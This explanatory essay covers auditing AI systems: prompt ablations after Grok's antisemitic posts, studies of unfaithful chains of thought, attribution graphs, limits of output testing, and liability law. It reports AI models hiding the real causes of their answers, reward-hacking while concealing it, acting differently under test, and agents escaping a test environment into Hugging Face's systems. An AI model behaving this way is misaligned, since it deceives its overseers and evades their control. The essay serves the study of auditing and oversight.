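An outsider can't delete hidden text from a prompt, even though that text may have caused the output. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement on X four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code that assembles the bot's input. The update had been active for 16 hours and had brought back outdated instructions.

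xAI's staff ran ablations, deletion tests of the kind described above, to find the lines responsible. They identified instructions to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok echo extremist views in users' posts. The company removed the instructions and said the problem was independent of the underlying language model.

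None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They led to the offensive posts in combination with other people's posts, which were also part of the input. xAI could isolate the lines because it controlled the whole input and could run the bot with and without each one. Outsiders could read only the instructions that xAI had published. Many suspected a published line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted that line on the day of the posts, but later said that other lines were responsible.

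The statement is plausible but hard to check. It gives no figures from the tests, and a company has an obvious interest in finding a cause that it can fix with a quick edit. A deletion test also keeps the model's weights fixed, so it can establish only that Grok posted these remarks with the instructions and not without them. A model with different training might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler, so the test doesn't rule out Grok's training as a contributing cause.

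### Asking the model for its reasons

Reading the model's chain of thought would be simpler for an auditor, but only if it can be trusted. To test this, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they take the hint to be the cause and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

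Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the omissions can't be explained by brevity.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. A second method, which searched for keywords and left the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the figure at 82.6%. These are the results for half of the models, starting with the one on which the two methods disagree most:

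| Model | Hint acknowledged, according to the judge model | Hint acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice as high here as in Anthropic's test. Young suggests this is because the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted looser acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the tests. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods give rates about 31 percentage points apart. Quoting any of these rates as a fixed property of a model would be a mistake.

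The rate also depends on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

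A newer test resembles how people now use models as agents that read emails and files as they work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the information revealed the user's politics. The researchers put the information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails, and gave it either as a plain summary or as raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

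The researchers counted a chain of thought as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than a mention. They then calculated how often a model follows the preference silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with an open chain of thought)

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those have an open chain of thought, the model follows silently in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. All 15 models followed silently more often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points, although the wording was identical. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed information in the user's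 message more often.

Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm side without the information, but some answers may still have matched the preference by chance. The pattern is still a problem for auditors, because an agent's input consists largely of tool results, which a user may never read.

Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in their answers. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers yes again when asked the reverse, and gives a plausible argument each time. The cause of its bias towards "yes" appears in neither argument. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

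Models do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many frontier models do better when meaningless filler text comes before the answer. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The filler contains no reasoning, so the improvement must come from this unwritten computation.

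In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' predictions were as good as those of another model that had read the whole chain of thought.

The hint tests examine only cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. They measure how often a model fails to mention such a hint, but not how often it cites something that had no effect. An auditor can reasonably treat a mention of a hint as a lead to check with a deletion test, but she should not treat the absence of a mention as evidence that the hint had no effect.

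### Tracing one prompt through the model

An auditor with white-box access can look for the cause inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are maps of the steps between one prompt and one token of the answer. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers train a replacement for part of the model. It imitates that part using 30 million features, many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
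2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Error terms, which nobody can interpret, make up the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes others, and the output, up or down. The strength of a connection is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its link to the second.
4. They drop the weak connections and group related features by hand.
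5. They return to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied.

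A graph can also rank the parts of a prompt by how much they contributed. In a medical example, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and the model proposed asking about visual disturbances. It had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. Her pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by her blood pressure. When researchers suppressed these features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis.

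Graphs can also expose a model's false account of its own reasoning. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to match. The researchers knew what to look for, but an auditor often would not.

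Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples they published were successes, so they are better than a typical result. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a short prompt took a few hours of human effort.

Later work has reduced the effort. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and describes the groups in words. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma 3 model that can read images. Computing the graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on one H100 chip. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected steps of a chain of thought to check whether they match the model's internal computation. Computing graphs faster does not necessarily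 make a larger share of prompts explainable.

A more basic gap is that the original method does not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one position in the text to another and so determines which words of the prompt can affect the answer. The method takes attention's behaviour on each prompt as given. In the cosine example, the graph therefore connects the user's 4 to the answer without explaining why the model used it. *ADAG* makes the same simplification.

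Each graph also covers only one token. At 20 minutes each, the graphs for a 300-token answer would take 100 hours to compute. An investigator would have to choose the few tokens that matter, such as "banana", and persuade the developer to give her access to the weights.

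## Why does testing a model's outputs not settle an audit?

Testing a language model's outputs rules out very little, even when it finds no failures. An auditor can measure how often a model fails by sending it prompts, judging the answers and counting the bad ones. This requires no knowledge of the training data, the weights or why the model gave a particular answer, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

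### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails in a fraction r of its uses, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a model with a failure rate of 3/n would pass all n tests about 5% of the time, and a worse model would pass less often. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure.

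| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in public use process billions a day. If a model passes 10,000 tests on prompts sampled at random from those it will receive in use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 failures per billion prompts. This bound is not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The importance of those possible failures also depends on their severity, since a failure could be bad gardening advice or a recipe for a nerve agent.

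Because the software picks tokens at random, a model can pass a test once and fail the same test later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they answered each one once and always chose the most probable token. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to 64%.

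Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of 10,000, even if all of them are harmless.

### Prompts that nobody has sent yet

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of future uses. An auditor with a random sample of last month's prompts can estimate last month's failure rate, but she can't assume that rate will hold next month. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules for AI in New York's courts, goes a little too far in concluding that statistical methods do not apply to newly generated documents. Williams contrasts generating documents with an older use of software, in which a program searches a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a case. The lawyers know how many documents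 are in the set, so they can measure what share of the relevant ones the program found. A newly generated document belongs to no such set.

Suppose the garden centre tests its chatbot on 10,000 questions from its summer customers and finds no dangerous answers. In October, people start asking which wild mushrooms they can eat. The bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of dangerous answers does not cover these questions, because the sample included no questions of this kind.

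*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives further reasons why tests before release are not enough. Users adapt to a system's answers and find uses that nobody planned, and companies build models into larger systems. An overall failure rate can also mislead, because programmers and teachers planning lessons use the same model very differently. If one group sends few of the prompts, the model could fail that group often and still have a low overall failure rate.

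Attackers violate the assumption altogether, because they search for prompts that make the model fail. If one of them publishes such a prompt, a failure that was extremely rare can become common within days.

To learn more from each test, Jones and colleagues measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as they try more prompts. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor.

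For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, two-thirds of its size. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, it should then shrink to about 2.7, or one time in 460, and for the worst of 100,000, to about 1.8, or one time in 60.

In experiments on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts for the worst prompt were too low in about a third of cases, which understates the danger. The method assumes that the test prompts and future prompts come from the same source. They did in these experiments, because a model wrote all of them from the same instructions. The method can therefore help forecast what happens with many more prompts of the same kind, but not with prompts on a new subject such as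 mushrooms.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed for a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to create a less safe version, draw answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it:

weight = p_original(answer) / p_unsafe(answer)

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of these answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original's failure rate is then 0.2/1,000, or one in 5,000. An auditor who drew 500 answers from the original would probably see no failures, but 500 from the unsafe version would include about 100. In the researchers' tests, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it requires access to activations and token probabilities, so an auditor who can only send prompts cannot use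 it. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, on the date it was tested. The update that led Grok to praise Hitler was active for 16 hours, so an audit that ended the day before the update would have missed it.

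Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access also cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it. If a filter blocks her request, she does not learn what the model would have written. In other cases, she may test a version that the public does not use. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators a version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Tests on that version are good evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often the public version fails.

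A developer that knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### The debate over black-box access

The current debate began in January 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. A black-box tester can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but without further assumptions, such as the random sampling behind the 3/n rule, no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no failures.

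An auditor with white-box access can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training has merely hidden a dangerous ability. She can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had come across as liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adapting its answers in this way. In practice such evidence may be rare, since a capable model's activations probably encode a user's politics even when its answers don't depend on them.

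*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box testing, which works for any type of model, is easy to repeat, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when an audit needs more than this. Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

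In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access with an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team limited to the public interface did not.

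This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one game with one restricted team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger experiment with an AI agent in place of human teams. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the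 model under investigation to continue as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

No tool that read or altered the model's internals did as well as the best black-box tools. A tool that pushed the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The model often claimed faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

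These results don't show that public access is enough. Consumer chat apps generally don't let users make a model continue plain text, and the agent never received the training data. The agent also used its tools poorly. One model cheated on programming tests, and an internal tool found activity related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more skilled auditor might have learned more from the same access.

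### Access, queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a study of how much deeper access helps compared with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audit tasks, and varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's output, or also the probabilities or raw score behind it, or also the activations of one or more hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
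- **Queries.** The probe received more or fewer of the model's responses.
- **Computing power.** The probe itself had more or fewer parameters.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

One task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The team trained 1,650 classifiers with a wide range of gaps, and the probe used 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

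Access to the model's internals matters little here because the gap is defined by the outputs. Suppose a hiring program accepts 60% of men and 50% of women. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 per group, it falls to about 1 point, and the auditor still doesn't need to look inside the program. Computing power helped in the study partly because a probe has to learn how to turn responses into an estimate. An auditor with enough queries can instead subtract one group's average from the other's.

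In another task, which was to detect whether a developer had tampered with the responses it reported, access mattered most.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the transcripts, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise gets right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. The score is the chance that a random lie looks more suspicious to the probe than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the average results across the four models:

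| What the probe saw | Trained on 100 transcripts | Trained on 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a slightly higher score than 3,000 transcripts without any.

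Looking one step inside the model probably helps so much because a reply of "true" is the same whether the model is honest or not. The activations behind the reply also contain information about the rest of the input, including the instruction to deceive. Much of this information is already present in the layer nearest the output, so examining layers further from it adds little.

The average hides differences between the models. Without any internal access, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added much more for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

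The study may overstate the advantage of internal access. The probe received the text only as a compressed word count. The lies were also false answers to factual questions, so an auditor could probably catch many of them from the text alone by looking up the facts. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

They also tested the probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lie. In the first, the model denies knowing something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it changes its usual answer because of such a purpose. In the third, it claims the opposite of an established description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on these. On the second kind, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

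Deeper access did not reliably help with unfamiliar lies. For the changed answers, the probe scored highest when it had access to only the text and token probabilities, and slightly lower when hidden layers were added. More training transcripts also lowered the scores of probes with access to hidden layers, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had fitted too closely to the lies used in training, and may partly have learned to recognise an instruction to lie. On Llama, the probe performed best on the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also instruct the model to lie.

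Like these probes, an auditor looking for a fault that nobody has described yet needs examples that she already knows to be lies, and such examples are hard to get for a model in public use.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, queries and computing power together for each purpose, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. This seems right for fairness, where a developer could offer more queries instead of its weights. The study is weaker evidence for other audits, because two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers and none gave the auditor the training data or all the weights, as the auditing game did.

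### Secrecy and scrutiny

Auditors usually get only the access the developer chooses to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, chains of thought or model internals. Developers' reasons for refusing include trade secrets, privacy and security.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Details of how a company trained its model would help its competitors. The training data may include personal information, such as a patient's hospital record, and copying the data for auditors would expose it again. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not get the weights back.

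But limiting auditors to black-box access does not remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have already used ordinary interfaces to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. Many of the remaining risks depend on how auditors get access. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors send their analysis programs to the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are standard in financial auditing, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

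These safeguards are incomplete. Some of the internal values an auditor might request would let her reconstruct the model's weights, so someone has to settle disputes over individual requests. The lie-detection results suggest a compromise for some audits, which is to give the auditor far less than a copy of the model. The probe got most of its benefit from one layer, summarised in 256 numbers per reply.

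Companies have recently become more willing to give auditors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. METR will examine the information privately and publish its conclusions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that in September, after similar offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, outside experts set out their own conditions in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

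The harder dispute is over what auditors may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that what a company regards as secret can overlap with what outsiders need to know to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

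A developer may have a good reason to keep its training method secret, but that doesn't justify editing the auditor's conclusions. An auditor can report that a model deceived its users in 2% of tests without revealing how the developer trained it. Reporting a conclusion is harder when the evidence for it is secret. If the auditor traces the deception to a particular reward used in training, for example, she may be unable to explain her finding without disclosing the method.

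In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers also could not query the main model involved, so in that respect they had less than black-box access.

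## Who is answerable when the cause of an output cannot be shown?

An auditor can report that she could not find the cause of an output, but a court still has to decide who pays for the harm. Someone who sues for compensation normally loses unless she proves that the defendant acted wrongfully, that she suffered harm, and that the wrongful act caused the harm. When the wrongful act is a choice of training data or a flaw in a model's design, the developer holds most of the evidence of what it did, and perhaps nobody has evidence of how that affected a particular output.

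The usual legal test of causation is a counterfactual: would the harm have happened but for the defendant's act? English civil courts ask which answer is more likely. Suppose a developer carelessly trains a model on a batch of unreliable health pages, and the rate of dangerous answers rises from 2 to 3 in 1,000. If the pages never prevented a dangerous answer, the share of dangerous answers that they caused is

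(3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3

A patient who followed one of these answers can show only a one-in-three chance that the pages caused it, so she loses her case. Every other patient loses too, although the developer's carelessness caused a third of the harm. The patients would also struggle to get the two rates, because measuring them requires training the model with and without the pages.

Courts have shifted the burden of proof in similar cases. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly toward a third man. A pellet hit him in the eye, and he could not prove whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he was not responsible. Lawmakers can also shift the burden with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. For generative AI, the effect of a presumption depends largely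 on which fact the court presumes.

### Whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of works from its training data, and gave opposite answers.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its model on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that both the memorisation and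 the outputs infringed copyright. The German exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, covered neither.

The court held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. It granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The court acknowledged that training data are hard to remove from a finished model, but as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains, it still required the company to prevent further infringements. A filter could stop ChatGPT from outputting the lyrics but would leave them in the weights, and the court had found their presence there infringing too.

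In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's main claim was that Stability had copied its photographs for training. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty withdrew this claim during the trial, admitting that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Nobody doubted that the copying had happened, since Stability had conceded that it used at least some of the works.

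Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy", which people in the UK had imported by downloading it. In her judgment, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible and that downloading the model counts as importing it. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it briefly held a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held such a copy. Training on Getty's images had altered the weights but left only patterns and features in them.

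The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Both sides in London accepted that the weights do not store the images, so the judge did not have to weigh evidence that they did. The Munich court had such evidence in ChatGPT's outputs. Memorisation varies widely between models and works, so neither court's answer is likely to hold for all of them. An English claimant with strong evidence that her book can be extracted from a particular model might still persuade a court that the model contains a copy. The model would have to be one that people in the UK can download, because the London judge held that a service running on servers abroad, such as Stability's DreamStudio, does not involve importing anything.

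Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some of Stable Diffusion's images carried versions of its watermarks. A watermark is unusual evidence because it points to a source without anyone having to trace the output through the model's weights. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes that the court held Stability, not the users, responsible for these images because Stability had chosen the training data and built and operated the system. A broader trade mark claim failed, even though the source could be identified, because Getty had no evidence of damage to its marks' reputation or of a change in consumers' behaviour.

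Both cases went to appeal. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reports that the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026. It also reports that the same regional court had ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. That ruling was not final either.

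In London, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. English courts have not ruled on whether training a model on copyright works without a licence is lawful, and this appeal will not settle the question, because Getty withdrew that claim.

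The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of these questions for Germany. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court referred to a pending case from Hungary, C-250/25. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested in that case that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles. The court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

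### Presuming that a work was used

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, and Stability conceded that it had used some of Getty's images. Most authors cannot count on such an admission. The tests available to outsiders are unreliable for a single work, and going to court to get the developer's records is expensive. BusinessCloud reported that after the ruling, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing one company and called for stronger transparency rules.

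A presumption of use would spare authors this step. The court would assume that a developer had trained on a work unless the developer proved otherwise. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for such a rule in cases where a developer has not met its transparency duties. The resolution is not binding, and only the European Commission can formally propose an EU law. The French Senate passed a bill in April 2026 that would apply the presumption more broadly, whenever any indication from the model's development, deployment or outputs makes the use of a work plausible. The bill then went to the National Assembly, which must approve it before it can become law.

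The main argument for the presumption is that the developer can check more easily than anyone else. It can search its training data for a novel, whereas the novelist has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the novel was there. The rule would also reward developers who keep good records. At present, a developer that deletes its training data makes a claim against it harder to prove, but under the presumption it would lose evidence it could use to defend itself.

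Opponents argue that developers would have to prove a negative. The objection is fair for a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model and never had the original training data. It is weaker for the company that trained the original model, although its search of that data could be inconclusive if it finds only similar texts. Brando warns that common similarity measures have no robust threshold for deciding whether one work derives from another.

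Another objection is that the presumption would sometimes be wrong. As the experiments with near-copies showed, a membership test can flag an article when the model has seen only similar versions of it. An author who relied on such a test could trigger the presumption even if the developer had never used her file. This error is less serious in copyright, because the law protects the work, not a particular file. If the developer trained on a pirated copy with a few changes, it probably still used the work. The error is more serious when the match comes from a short quotation or from a source that the article and the training text share.

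I think the hardest part is deciding what should trigger the presumption. If a book only had to be available online, the presumption would cover nearly everything on the web. It might often be correct for the largest models, but a small developer with a narrow dataset would have to answer claims about works it never used. If an author first had to extract a long passage from the model, the rule would mainly help those who already have good evidence.

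The presumption also covers only one of the facts a claimant needs. It would not establish that a given output came from the work, or that the use was unlawful, since the developer could still rely on the exception for text and data mining. It would probably not have changed the result in either November case, because OpenAI had not disputed the use of the lyrics, and Getty's problems were where the training took place and what "copy" means. The rule would mostly help people who can't afford to bring a case now.

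### False statements about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives someone who finds a false statement about herself in a chatbot's answer a right to know where it came from and to have it corrected. A company that did not get her data from her must tell her "any available information" about their source, and it must correct inaccurate data without undue delay. Unlike ordinary liability law, the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

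The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rights with complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the man's name, but this would also block other information about him. He had also asked what data the company held about him and where they came from, and noyb says OpenAI did not answer adequately.

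The second complaint, to the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned a private individual. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT was using web search and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

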